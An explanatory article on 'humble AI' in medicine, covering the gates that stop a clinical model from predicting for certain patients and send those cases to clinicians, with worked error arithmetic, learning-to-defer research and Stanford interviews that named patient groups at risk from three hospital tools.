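# Humble AI in medicine: limiting where a model may predict and sending the other cases to clinicians

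## Restricting where a model predicts, and how that differs from changing the model

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or an X-ray image, and estimates, for example, how likely the patient is to need intensive care or how likely a scan is to show a tumour. Such models are right more often for some patients than for others. A hospital that finds cases where a model is unreliable can ask the developers to change it. It can also leave the model as it is and stop using its predictions for those cases, so that a clinician decides them instead. The cases and outputs for which the hospital still uses the predictions make up the model's restricted prediction space. Deferral means handing a case to a human expert instead of using the model's prediction. Some researchers and companies call such arrangements "humble AI", though they mean rather different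 things by it.

Suppose an 84-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A model trained mostly on people under 70 predicts from his triage record that he will not need intensive care within 24 hours. Nobody can tell at that moment whether the prediction is wrong. But the hospital may know that the model errs far more often on patients like him, which is reason enough to ask whether anyone should act on the prediction.

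Write x for what the record holds about him and y for what actually happens. The model is a function f, and f(x) is its prediction. A gate, g, returns 1 if the hospital may use the prediction for this patient and 0 if it may not. The clinician's own decision is h(x). The whole system then works like this:

use f(x) when g(x) = 1, and h(x) when g(x) = 0.

The notation h(x) is slightly simplified, because a doctor can talk to the man and notice things that aren't in any record. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate letter for the information the human has. When g(x) = 0, the model abstains, meaning it gives no prediction. If a person then takes the case, the abstention becomes a deferral.

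Coverage is the share of cases for which the system uses the model's prediction:

coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it covers:

selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y, given that g(x) = 1)

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define selective risk and coverage more generally, using any measure of loss instead of a count of errors. They also note that a stricter gate can lower selective risk but reduces coverage. A model that predicts only for the easiest patient in a thousand may have a selective risk of zero and still be useless.

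Selective risk leaves out everybody behind the gate. *Overcoming Common Flaws* makes this explicit: as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) puts it, the measure captures the risk of a "silent" failure in a prediction that the system has already accepted. How the deferred patients fared is a separate matter, and for that one needs the total system error:

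system error = P(f(x) ≠ y and g(x) = 1) + P(h(x) ≠ y and g(x) = 0)

Put another way, it is coverage times selective risk, plus the deferred share times the clinicians' error rate on the deferred cases. Mozannar and colleagues train their systems to minimise this quantity. (Their gate runs the other way round, with 1 meaning "defer".)

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are over 80. These 100 are a vulnerable group, meaning that this particular model is more likely to harm them, whether or not the law protects them as a group. The model errs on 20% of the patients in the vulnerable group and 5% of the others. Clinicians err on 8% of patients in each group. The developers could retrain the model, which would lower its error rate to 12% in the vulnerable group but raise it to 6% among the other patients.

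| Arrangement | Errors among the 900 others | Errors among the 100 in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model for everyone | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Clinicians for everyone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Original model, group deferred | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Retrained model for everyone | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Retrained model, group deferred | 54 | 8 | 62 |

Deferring the group lowers the total from 65 errors to 53. Coverage is 90%, selective risk is 5% and system error is 5.3%. Retraining raises the total to 66, because it removes eight errors inside the group but adds nine outside it, where the error rate rises by one percentage point across 900 people. Somebody might still prefer 66 errors spread more evenly to 65 concentrated on old patients, and the totals cannot settle that question of fairness. In this example, deferral avoids the choice because the group does better than under either model and nobody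 else does worse.

This result depends on the clinicians' 8% error rate on the deferred group. If that rate is e instead, the total number of errors under deferral is 45 + 100e, which is lower than the original model's 65 only when e is below 0.20. At exactly 20%, the totals are equal, but clinicians have 100 more cases to decide. At 30%, the total is 75, ten more than if the hospital used the model for everyone. The selective risk would still be 5%, so a hospital that published only that figure could not tell whether deferral had reduced or increased total errors.

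The clinicians' usual 8% often shouldn't be expected to hold for these patients, because whatever makes a patient hard for a model (unusual symptoms, several diseases at once, a poor image) can also make the patient hard for a doctor. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even poorer at it. The system then does better if the model predicts even when it is unsure. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated emergency care from hospital records and found that the value of withholding predictions depended on whether the model or the human performed better to begin with.

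The break-even point is uncertain. If the 20% comes from 20 errors in 100 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true error rate in the group is about 13% to 29%. Clinicians who err on 15% of such patients might therefore be clearly better than the model or slightly worse.

Deferring cases also takes clinicians' time. To avoid 12 errors, the hospital's clinicians make 100 extra decisions, a little over eight per error avoided. Mozannar and colleagues account for limited clinician time mathematically by capping the share of cases that the system may defer. If the clinicians here could take only 50 of the 100 cases, chosen at random, the total would be 45 + 10 + 4 = 59 errors.

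### Limits on inputs, on outputs and on confidence

The gate in the example limits inputs according to who the patient is. The simplest limit on inputs is an exclusion rule, written in advance, that lists the patients or situations for which the hospital does not use the model, such as patients over 80, patients with a transplanted organ, or images from the old scanner. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) mentions medical diagnosis as one of the uses where making no prediction for a badly served subpopulation may be better than making a poor or harmful one.

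Software can also do the filtering, by comparing each new patient with the training data and withholding predictions for those who look too different. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection. The filter runs before the model and can be added to any model, including one already in use. Staff can also see why a given patient got no prediction. The filter can flag an 84-year-old as unfamiliar, but because it shares no information with the model, it will pass an ordinary 50-year-old whose case the model gets wrong.

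A limit on outputs restricts which labels or actions the hospital accepts from the model, whoever the patient is. Suppose the emergency department treats "will need intensive care" as a prompt to look again and ignores "will not need intensive care". The model can still raise false alarms, but staff will no longer send a sick patient home because it wrongly predicted that he would not need intensive care. (In the notation above, g can still be a function of x alone, because x determines f(x).) A limit like this makes sense when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, a difference that a count of errors doesn't show. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) account for this difference in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by assigning separate costs to the model's decisions and the expert's. These costs can vary with the patient and the outcome, and each consultation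 can have its own cost.

A limit on confidence uses the model's estimate of how sure it is. The hospital sets a confidence threshold, and every case below it goes to a clinician. For a risk score between 0 and 1, Madras and colleagues describe two cut-offs. A score below the lower one counts as a "no", a score above the upper one counts as a "yes", and anything in between goes to the human. Hospitals often choose the threshold based on staffing rather than medical considerations. They decide what share of cases the model should handle, called its coverage, and then find the threshold that produces it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this second step coverage-calibration and carries it out after training.

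A confidence threshold uses the model's output, so it can catch what Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity. These are cases where patients resemble those in the training data, but the two outcomes overlap or the model is too simple to separate them. More data of the same sort will not always help with such cases. The threshold works only as well as the confidence score it uses.

So it matters whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom such a model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the disease. Fisch and colleagues take the case of a patient whose real chance of developing lung cancer is 30%. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, so it is a good prediction if only errors are counted, but a doctor who knew about the 30% risk might plan the patient's care quite differently. A gate that accepts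 only clear-cut cases would withhold the predictions a radiologist finds most useful. They therefore leave the underlying model unchanged and train a gate that abstains when the stated probability is untrustworthy. Among the accepted cases, about 70 in 100 patients given a risk of 0.7 should then have the disease.

A worse problem with confidence thresholds, especially for vulnerable groups, is that they can widen gaps in accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of them on five datasets of images and text. As the threshold rose and coverage fell, average accuracy improved on all five, but the group that each model served worst benefited much less. On a task about pairs of sentences, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.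 On a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about those people when it was more confident.

One of the five sets shows how this can happen in medicine. The task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat that condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated. Some of these errors come with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't stop them. An exclusion rule could stop them if somebody already knew about the problem and could recognise the patients in time.

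### What changing the model involves

Developers can repair f itself in several ways. They can retrain it on newer data or on more patients from the group. They can reweight the data, so that an error on a patient over 80 counts for more during training than an error on a patient of 40. They can also add a fairness constraint, a condition that the trained system must meet or at least approach. Madras and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the differences between two groups in false-positive and false-negative rates, and they note that such constraints can provably reduce accuracy. All of these methods produce a new f, whose predictions may change for any patient, including the 900 whom the old model served well. The nine extra errors in the worked example represent such changes.

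Per-group thresholds resemble the gate more closely. The risk scores stay the same, but the hospital acts at a different score for each group, perhaps 10% for most patients and 6% for those over 80. The lower threshold catches more of the sick patients over 80 but raises more false alarms among the healthy ones. It cannot help much when the scores barely distinguish the sick from the healthy in that group, and every patient still gets a prediction. A confidence threshold, by contrast, determines whether the system uses the prediction at all.

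Restricting a model's inputs and retraining it require different testing. When a hospital limits the inputs, f(x) stays the same for every patient who remains, so the hospital can estimate the new selective risk by removing the excluded patients from the old test results and recalculating. It still has to test the gate and measure how well clinicians handle the cases they now receive, which the old results may not show. It should also avoid choosing the exclusions and measuring the improvement on the same data, because that overstates the improvement. After retraining, the old results no longer describe the model in use, so the hospital has to repeat the testing for all patients.

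Some regulators draw a similar line. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI devices can describe planned modifications in advance, along with the methods for developing and validating them and an assessment of their impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker does not have to file a new submission for each planned change. European guidance on "significant changes" covers only devices still on the market under certificates from the EU's former directives, according to *MDCG 2020-3* by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy. OpenRegulatory lists a change of algorithm as significant and says that a change of intended use always counts unless it narrows that use. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2020), a law firm's bulletin, reports the same exception.

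A limit is also easy to reverse. If clinicians turn out to err on 30% of the deferred patients, the hospital can delete the exclusion rule the same day and return to its old system. It can also reinstate an old model after a bad retraining if it kept a copy, but discovering that the retraining was bad takes longer because it may have caused errors for any of the patients.

Limiting where a model predicts leaves some problems unsolved. In the worked example, 53 errors remain under deferral, and 45 of them are the model's own errors on patients outside the group, which the limit does not reduce. Patients over 80 also still lack a working tool. If the model's predictions speed up treatment, only the other patients will benefit until somebody collects the data needed to serve this group properly. A limit on inputs also requires identifying who is in the group at the time of prediction, and the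 relevant trait may be missing from the record.

Changing a model and restricting where it predicts can work together. Jones and colleagues trained models with a method that evens out accuracy across groups when no cases are withheld. Applying confidence thresholds to these models improved accuracy in every group. A hospital that plans to rely on a confidence threshold may therefore need to repair the model first, but this training method required group labels, which developers do not always have.

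### Learning to defer

So far, we have assumed that developers add the gate to a finished model. Learning to defer is the borderline case, because developers may train the gate and the model together.

Learning to defer grew out of an older technique, rejection learning, which sets a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is c for abstaining and 1 for a wrong prediction, the best policy is to predict whenever the model is at least 1 − c confident, as Mozannar and Sontag explain. The penalty for abstaining is the same for every patient, no matter who takes over, although every doctor does better on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues replaced this fixed penalty with the human decision-maker's loss on each case. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case.

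Mozannar and Sontag derived the rule that minimises total system error. For a patient with record x, the system should defer when

P(h(x) = y, given x) ≥ the highest probability of any single label, given x.

The left side is the chance that the clinician is right, and the right side is the chance that the best possible prediction from x is right. This is the break-even point from the worked example, applied to a single patient instead of a group of 100. A plain confidence threshold is flawed because it depends only on the right side.

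The rule doesn't require changing the model. Developers can train f as usual, separately estimate how often the clinician is right on similar cases, and compare that estimate with f's output. The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also avoids training the gate. For each case, it computes the set of labels that remain plausible given the model's output. If more than one remains, it checks how well each available expert has distinguished between those labels in the past. A radiologist who is mediocre overall but good at distinguishing pneumonia from heart failure would get the cases where those are the two plausible labels.

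Mozannar and Sontag use a toy problem to show why training the model and the gate together can help. The data fall into two groups, an expert classifies the larger one perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line. Training the model by itself produces the line with the lowest average error over both groups, which probably separates neither of them well. Training it jointly with the gate lets it fit the smaller group, because the expert handles the larger one. The last row of the worked example shows the reverse mistake. The developers gave up accuracy among the 900 to improve the model for patients over 80, but the gate then kept the model from predicting for those patients.

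Joint training therefore loses some of the advantages of a limit. It changes the model, so the model needs to be tested again. The hospital also can no longer remove the gate at will, because the model may perform very badly on patients the gate excluded during training. If someone opens the gate during a staff shortage, those patients will get predictions that nobody meant to use.

The training data are also expensive to collect. Mozannar and colleagues need the human's decision and a separately obtained true answer for every case. For a chest X-ray, these might be one radiologist's reading and the consensus of three or more others. Training can also be computationally hard. They prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a linear model and linear gate that together do even slightly better than a coin toss, even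 when a pair with zero error exists. In practice they use an exact method for problems of moderate size and an approximation for larger ones.

Clinicians' error rates, the left-hand side of the rule, also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography exercise with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A gate tuned to the early figure would send too many cases to the radiologists by late morning. The paper's own gate tracks how often the expert was right on recent cases and shifts work to the model when the expert's accuracy falls. On three tasks, including chest X-ray diagnosis, it outperformed gates that ignore time, though all the experts in these tests were simulated. The system can measure the expert's accuracy only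 on the cases it defers, and only after someone has checked them. Clinicians' error rates may also change because they know the model has abstained, an effect that *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested with 259 clinicians.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) names medical triage as a possible use of learning to defer and lists what could go wrong there: too much reliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between subgroups, and unclear accountability when a model and a human share a decision. Accountability can also be unclear with a simple exclusion rule, but someone wrote that rule and can be asked about it, whereas a learned gate may send a patient to the clinician for reasons that nobody wrote down.

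### Two uses of "humble AI"

The phrase "humble AI" has no single agreed meaning. In June 2020 the software company DataRobot (2020) added a feature called Humble AI to its platform for running predictive models. The customer writes rules for a model already in service, each with a trigger and an action, and the software checks them each time the model makes a prediction. The trigger may be an uncertain prediction, a numerical input unlike those in the training data, or a category that the customer has not listed as expected. The action may be to override the prediction with a preset value, to return an error instead of a prediction, or to leave the prediction unchanged and count how often the trigger fires.

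These triggers are limits on confidence and on inputs, and they leave f unchanged. DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020) also distinguishes humility rules from changing the model. Ordinary monitoring tracks statistics over a long period to show when a model needs retraining, while a humility rule acts immediately on a single prediction. Of the actions a rule can take, returning an error is abstention, and it becomes deferral only if the customer has arranged for a person to pick up the case. Overriding the prediction is neither, because the system still issues a value in place of the model's. In a hospital, overriding could be more dangerous than returning an error, because a clinician may mistake a "safe" default for an assessment of the patient.

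In the current version, much depends on the person who writes the rules. According to DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, only the owner of a deployment can define or edit them, and there can be no more than ten. The company's two recommended rules take no action, so the owner can use them as a trial run to see how much a stricter rule would reduce coverage. If two rules would override the same prediction with different values, the one higher in the list takes priority, but a rule that returns an error takes priority over both.

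The other use is a moral argument. *Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that predict how people will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will turn up in court, or a parent will keep a child safe. Institutions notice when they trust someone who lets them down, but they seldom notice when they refuse someone trustworthy, because a person denied a loan has no chance to repay it. Knowles and colleagues argue that people experience such refusals as judgements on their character, and that those wrongly marked as untrustworthy come to distrust AI.

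Knowles and colleagues propose three things: scepticism about what a statistical model can know, curiosity about how people would have acted if someone had trusted them, and a commitment to avoid distrusting trustworthy people even when that reduces efficiency. One of their examples of commitment is a system that flags uncertain predictions and passes those decisions to a human, who can weigh circumstances and excuses. This is deferral, but much of the rest of their proposal is not. They also want developers to look for new kinds of evidence about people, reconsider how much weight to give each type of error, and move decision thresholds, and several of these steps change the model. Their concern about who gets wrongly refused could even count against restricting where a model predicts, if the people whose cases are excluded get slower or worse decisions than everyone else.

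Later writers have used the phrase in other ways. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) applied the 2023 argument to hiring software. They estimated how uncertain each candidate's rank was and designed a display that showed this uncertainty to recruiters. The display informs recruiters, but the model still ranks every candidate. In medicine, *Beyond overconfidence* treats humility as a capacity to build into the system, including the ability to defer. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* counts a medical AI as humble, in a derivative sense, if it consistently avoids claiming more authority or completeness than it has.

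## How clinicians at Stanford named the patients a tool may fail

An exclusion rule works only if somebody can name the patients it should cover, preferably before the model harms them. Developers often find this hard. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, quote a software engineer from an earlier study who thought developers learned about unfairness only after release, "if someone raises hell online". They wanted to find out which groups researchers check for, and whether asking people in a hospital would identify others.

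For the first part, they searched an archive of biomedical papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 73 studies that assessed whether healthcare AI was fair to different groups. Of these, 66 (90%) used demographic labels, mostly sex (49 studies), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Fourteen (19%) used socioeconomic labels such as income or type of insurance. Only ten (14%) used clinical ones, such as a patient's other diseases or the size of a tumour, and four (5%) used features of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. A study could count in more than one category. None of the 73 looked at disability, which many legal systems protect, or at patients with limited English.

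The search may slightly exaggerate the pattern because it found only papers containing the phrase "bias mitigation". That is a term from fairness research, and a kidney specialist who reports that a model does badly on dialysis patients may never use it. But the 73 studies do show where people look when they set out to find bias, and people who look only there can miss problems. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of an FDA-cleared breast-screening system. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, so it would have passed a purely demographic check, but it performed worse for some groups defined by imaging or pathology.

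### Asking who might be harmed

Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, reviews every AI tool proposed for use there through a process called FURM, for "Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) describes three stages, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it and how to measure its effects. The first stage includes the ethics interviews, a simulation of the tool's usefulness and a financial forecast. The interviews cover seven principles, and interviewers may ask, for example, whether the model could work better for some patients than others (equity) or whether people can switch it off (governance). The main aim of the interviews is to find "value collisions", where developers, clinicians and patients want different things from a tool, and naming vulnerable groups is something of a by-product.

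HEAL-AI, the Stanford lab that runs the interviews, says on its *Our Process* page that it speaks to eight to ten people about each tool and aims to finish within 30 days. The lab's report goes to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead, so the people who name the vulnerable patients only advise on the tool's limit.

Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a standing panel of 14 patients who receive training in the basics of AI and discuss proposed tools in focus groups. The panel also reviews the draft ethics reports.

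Mahamadou and colleagues used interviews with 28 people about three tools, held between August 2024 and January 2025. Twenty people spoke alone, and eight patients spoke in two focus groups of four. Interviewers asked whether any groups of patients or clinicians "might be more likely to be harmed than others", and whether the interviewees had concerns about how the developers had trained the model.

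The paper calls the tools LabAlert, HeartRead and SendOff. LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable and, if so, alerts the doctor that the test may have little value. HeartRead uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients who may need an ultrasound scan for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. This thickening of the heart muscle affects about 1 person in 500. SendOff predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital within 30 days of going home, so that staff can give them priority for a programme that supports older adults after discharge.

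The interviews produced 11 groups.

| Tool | Group | Who raised it | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Patients on anticoagulants | Clinician | Bleeding after a run of stable results |
| LabAlert | Patients with few platelets | Same clinician | High risk of bleeding |
| LabAlert | Patients having chemotherapy | Same clinician | High risk of bleeding |
| LabAlert | Patients on dialysis | Another clinician | Fluctuating results, so no alert |
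| LabAlert | Patients grouped by length of stay | Developer | Long-stay patients may benefit most |
| LabAlert | Patients with cancer, heart disease or sepsis | Developer | Clinical situations differ |
| HeartRead | Young Black athletes | Developer | A normal ECG can look diseased |
| SendOff | Patients with limited English | Clinician and patients | Trouble following discharge instructions |
| SendOff | Patients who are homeless, uninsured or short of money | Patients, clinicians and developers | General vulnerability after discharge |
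| SendOff | Patients from outside Stanford | Patient | Too few in the training data |
| SendOff | Patients with mental illness, diabetes, weak immunity or frailty | Developer | Earlier versions did worse for them |

Clinicians named four of the six LabAlert groups, but developers named as many groups across the three tools. One developer knew that earlier versions of SendOff had underperformed for certain patients, which a doctor on the ward could hardly have known. That is the only entry based on how a tool had performed, and the others are informed predictions about where a tool might do harm.

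Mahamadou and colleagues identified these groups so that developers could include them in fairness checks. They did not measure how often the tools erred in any group. They also did not test deferral, so the study cannot show whether these patients would do better if clinicians decided without the tool.

### Why a correct prediction can still mislead

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, drops when a patient loses blood. Suppose a man who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, comes in with a bleeding ulcer. His doctors stop the drug, the bleeding stops, and his haemoglobin holds steady for three days. On the fourth day they restart the drug. The stable results all come from days when he wasn't taking it, so they are poor evidence of what will happen now that he is. The clinician who raised this problem would want several more days of monitoring and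 doubted that an AI tool could take the restarted drug into account, "at least in this early stage".

LabAlert receives medications as an input, so it could learn that restarting an anticoagulant makes the next result less certain. Even then, an accurate prediction might not justify skipping the test. If the model is perfectly calibrated and gives a 95% chance that tomorrow's haemoglobin will be stable, that is a fair reason to skip the test for most patients, but for this man the remaining 5% may be a new bleed, which is why the doctor ordered the test. Whether to test depends on both how likely a drop is and how much harm missing it would do. An exclusion rule could fix this problem, but retraining the model to be more accurate would not.

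The two other bleeding risks are similar. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood clot. Chemotherapy can suppress the bone marrow that makes them, so a patient's count may be normal on Monday and fall throughout the next week. Doctors expect the fall and want to see how low the count goes.

Dialysis patients are a different case because a machine periodically clears waste from their blood, so some of their results rise and fall with the sessions. The clinician who mentioned them thought these swings might stop the alert from appearing, in which case staff would go on drawing blood unnecessarily. A rule excluding dialysis patients would guarantee that the alert never appeared for them. If the clinician is right, they probably need a model that accounts for the timing of their sessions.

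The likely mistake with HeartRead is a false alarm. Inverted T waves and very large QRS complexes, two features of an ECG trace, would suggest hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in someone of northern European ancestry, but the developer pointed out that they can be completely normal in a young Black football player. Excluding young Black athletes would spare them needless scans, but the tool could then no longer help find the disease in those who have it.

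SendOff may rate patients who need an interpreter as low risk because it cannot predict from the clinical record how language will affect their care after discharge. Many discharge instructions and medicine labels are in English, and a patient who cannot follow them may take the wrong dose and end up back in hospital. Limiting which predictions staff use for these patients might work better than excluding them from the tool. Staff could act on a "high risk" prediction, but ignore a "low risk" one and judge for themselves whether the patient needs the programme.

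Length of stay is on the list because a developer said that long-stay patients would probably benefit most from LabAlert, since daily test orders keep running after everyone has forgotten about them. Mahamadou and colleagues infer from this that the tool may underperform for short stays. They may be right, but nobody quoted in the paper named short-stay patients as likely to be harmed.

### How far to trust the list

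All three cases come from one hospital system, and Mahamadou and colleagues call for replication elsewhere. They also interviewed few people. For LabAlert, they spoke with two physicians who might use the tool, three physician-informaticists who had helped to develop it, and three patients. In the passages they quote, the two prospective users named four groups between them, with no overlap, so a third user might well have named another.

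If each person interviewed has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular risk, and they think independently, two people will both miss it about half the time and eight people will all miss it about 6% of the time. Doctors who trained together and work on the same wards will tend to overlook the same things, so the real chance that everyone misses a risk is probably higher.

Experts may also name the wrong groups, because the patients who worry doctors aren't always the ones a model gets wrong. The chest X-ray model that Jones and colleagues tested failed on patients without chest tubes, which few doctors would have guessed from treating patients. Conversely, dialysis patients' results may swing so regularly that a model predicts them well. One of the LabAlert clinicians could think of no way in which the tool would be unfair to racial minorities. That opinion is worth recording, but the tool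 still needs to be checked for unfairness.

The obvious check is to run the tool on old records and compare its error rate in each named group with that among everyone else. Statistical methods can also search for badly served groups that nobody has named, and Mahamadou and colleagues present their interviews as a complement to these methods. One advantage of interviews is that they can reveal harms that happen after the prediction, such as a misread medicine label. A test of the model's accuracy might record the resulting readmission as an error without showing its cause.

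Missing data hampers both kinds of check, because hospitals do not reliably record whether patients have limited English or unstable housing. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding standard fields for interpreter use, preferred language for discharge instructions and housing stability. They acknowledge that collecting more data costs money and raises privacy concerns, and suggest asking stakeholders which few extra fields matter most for a given tool.

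### From a named group to an exclusion rule

"Patients on anticoagulants" is a worry, and it takes several further decisions to turn it into a rule. The rule below is only an illustration. Neither Stanford nor Mahamadou and colleagues propose it, and its numbers are invented:

*LabAlert shows no alert about blood counts for a patient who has had a gastrointestinal bleed during this admission and restarted an anticoagulant in the past five days. The treating doctor can add or remove a patient. A named haematologist reviews the rule after six months.*

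The definition is much narrower than the group in the table. Many hospital patients receive an anticoagulant only to prevent clots, and excluding all of them would sharply cut the tool's coverage. The clinician's example was more specific because it involved a recent bleed and a restarted drug. For patients with few platelets, the definition would need a cutoff for the platelet count. MDedge's *Transfusion threshold and bleeding risk in malignancy-related thrombocytopenia* notes that in patients having chemotherapy or a stem cell transplant, the association between platelet counts and bleeding is unclear except at very low counts.

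Next, the hospital has to identify the patients in its data who meet the definition. The record of medicines given will show an anticoagulant dose after a gap. The bleed is harder to find because staff may not enter the diagnosis code until later, so the rule might also include urgent endoscopies or blood transfusions. Both will pick up some patients who never had a gastrointestinal bleed and miss some who did. Somebody should read a few dozen of the selected records before the hospital starts using the rule.

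The five-day window is a guess at what the clinician meant by "several days". Other projects use different windows for different purposes. *Integrating High-Value Care and Environmental Sustainability to Reduce Unnecessary Laboratory Testing*, a Boston project to teach doctors to order fewer tests, left out blood draws within 12 hours of a transfer to intensive care, an emergency call or an operation. Twelve hours would be too short here because a bleed after restarting an anticoagulant can take longer to show.

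Someone also needs to review whom the rule excludes, because the data will miss some patients who should be excluded. A trial in kidney disease, *A Pragmatic Cluster Randomized Trial of an Electronic Clinical Decision Support System*, sensibly divided this work between software and doctors. The software first removed patients whose records showed conditions such as a kidney transplant or dementia. The researchers then sent each doctor a list of the remaining patients and asked them to remove those with conditions that the records captured unreliably, such as pregnancy or a life expectancy under six months. With LabAlert, the treating doctor always makes the final decision about the test. Excluding a patient removes advice that might have swayed that decision, which matters most if the doctor is busy and prone to automation bias.

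Finally, the review date gives the hospital a reason to collect evidence. Excluded patients still have their tests, so the hospital can run LabAlert on them without showing anyone the predictions, then compare each prediction with the real result. It can't do this when a doctor follows an alert and cancels a test, because there is no result to compare. Suppose LabAlert predicts "stable" for 400 different excluded patients and none of them had a serious fall in haemoglobin. The true rate of such falls is then probably below 1%, and the haematologist might shorten the window or drop the rule. If there were ten serious falls, the rule should stay. For a rare group, collecting that many cases may take far longer than six months.

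### Which patients other tools leave out

Hospitals have been trying to cut repeat blood tests for decades, mostly with simple rules. The systematic review *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals* includes a randomized trial by Bates and colleagues with more than 11,000 patients, in which doctors saw a reminder if they reordered a test too soon. Staff performed 27% of the redundant tests in the reminder group, compared with 51% in the control group. This kind of rule depends on the time since the last test and makes no prediction about the patient.

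Machine learning offered a way to judge each test separately. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, a Stanford-led study from 2019, used patients' vital signs, demographics and other results to predict which tests would add little. It set a conservative target of about 95% of the model's negative predictions being right. About one in 20 would still be wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors cluster in patients like the man with the ulcer.

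Stanford has since run a randomized pilot of an alert that predicts when a complete blood count, which includes haemoglobin and platelets, will be stable. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 9,270 admissions in eight acute care units at two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, against 1.82 in the comparison group. This 15% reduction amounts to about one test avoided for every three or four alerts. The pilot found no adverse effect on secondary safety outcomes.

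SmartAlert resembles LabAlert, but Mahamadou and colleagues do not say they are the same tool, so the pilot's results may not apply to LabAlert. SmartAlert excluded patients in intensive care and those having bone marrow transplants, probably because blood counts can change within hours in intensive care patients, and doctors expect them to collapse and then recover in transplant patients. The overall safety result is reassuring for the remaining patients, but it is weaker evidence for any small group among them, because a few extra missed bleeds in patients restarting anticoagulants would barely change an average over thousands of admissions.

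Hospitals can also limit an alert to certain kinds of order. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes an alert for blood counts with a differential, which breaks down the white cells by type. It targets orders for the test daily, more than once a day or "as needed". Daily orders made up 56% of the recurring inpatient orders for this test each month, although the clinicians consulted from medicine and oncology agreed that daily testing was unnecessary. The alert interrupts doctors, but they can click past it and still order the test if they are worried about a particular patient.

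The conditions that trigger an alert can exclude vulnerable patients. In *Initiative to reduce unnecessary routine daily testing of complete blood counts*, Cho, Israilov and colleagues tested an alert in 11 New York hospitals that serve many poor and uninsured patients. It asked doctors to remove an order for a blood count if the patient's last two counts within 72 hours had shown normal white cells and platelets. Patients with low platelets could not trigger it, so they needed no separate rule. But these conditions would not protect the man restarting his anticoagulant if his white cells and platelets were normal on both counts.

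Reports on other projects include less about who was left out or what happened to patients. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes how UCLA researchers randomized an alert against repeating a test of long-term blood sugar within 30 days. The main limits on the alert were the choice of test and interval. At New York University, Saxena, Yang and colleagues reported fewer blood count tests in *A Campus Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, but they had not yet assessed whether the quality of care was maintained.

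SmartAlert makes no predictions in intensive care, but the review *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* describes several models built specifically to reduce unnecessary tests there. Intensive care patients have much to gain if such a model works, because patients left out of a tool like this have more blood tests. Stanford Medicine's *Is that blood test really necessary?* (2019) quotes a physician, Jason Hom, on patients who become delirious after staff wake them at all hours for blood tests, and on others who become anaemic from having so much blood taken. *Creating and evaluating a decision support tool to reduce critically low hemoglobin* lists frequent blood draws alongside anticoagulants among the risk factors for bleeding in hospital. A rule that keeps the man with the ulcer under close watch may be right for five days, but if nobody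 ends it, the extra tests will start to lower his haemoglobin, which they are supposed to monitor.

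## How clinical hazards limited a sepsis model's recommendations

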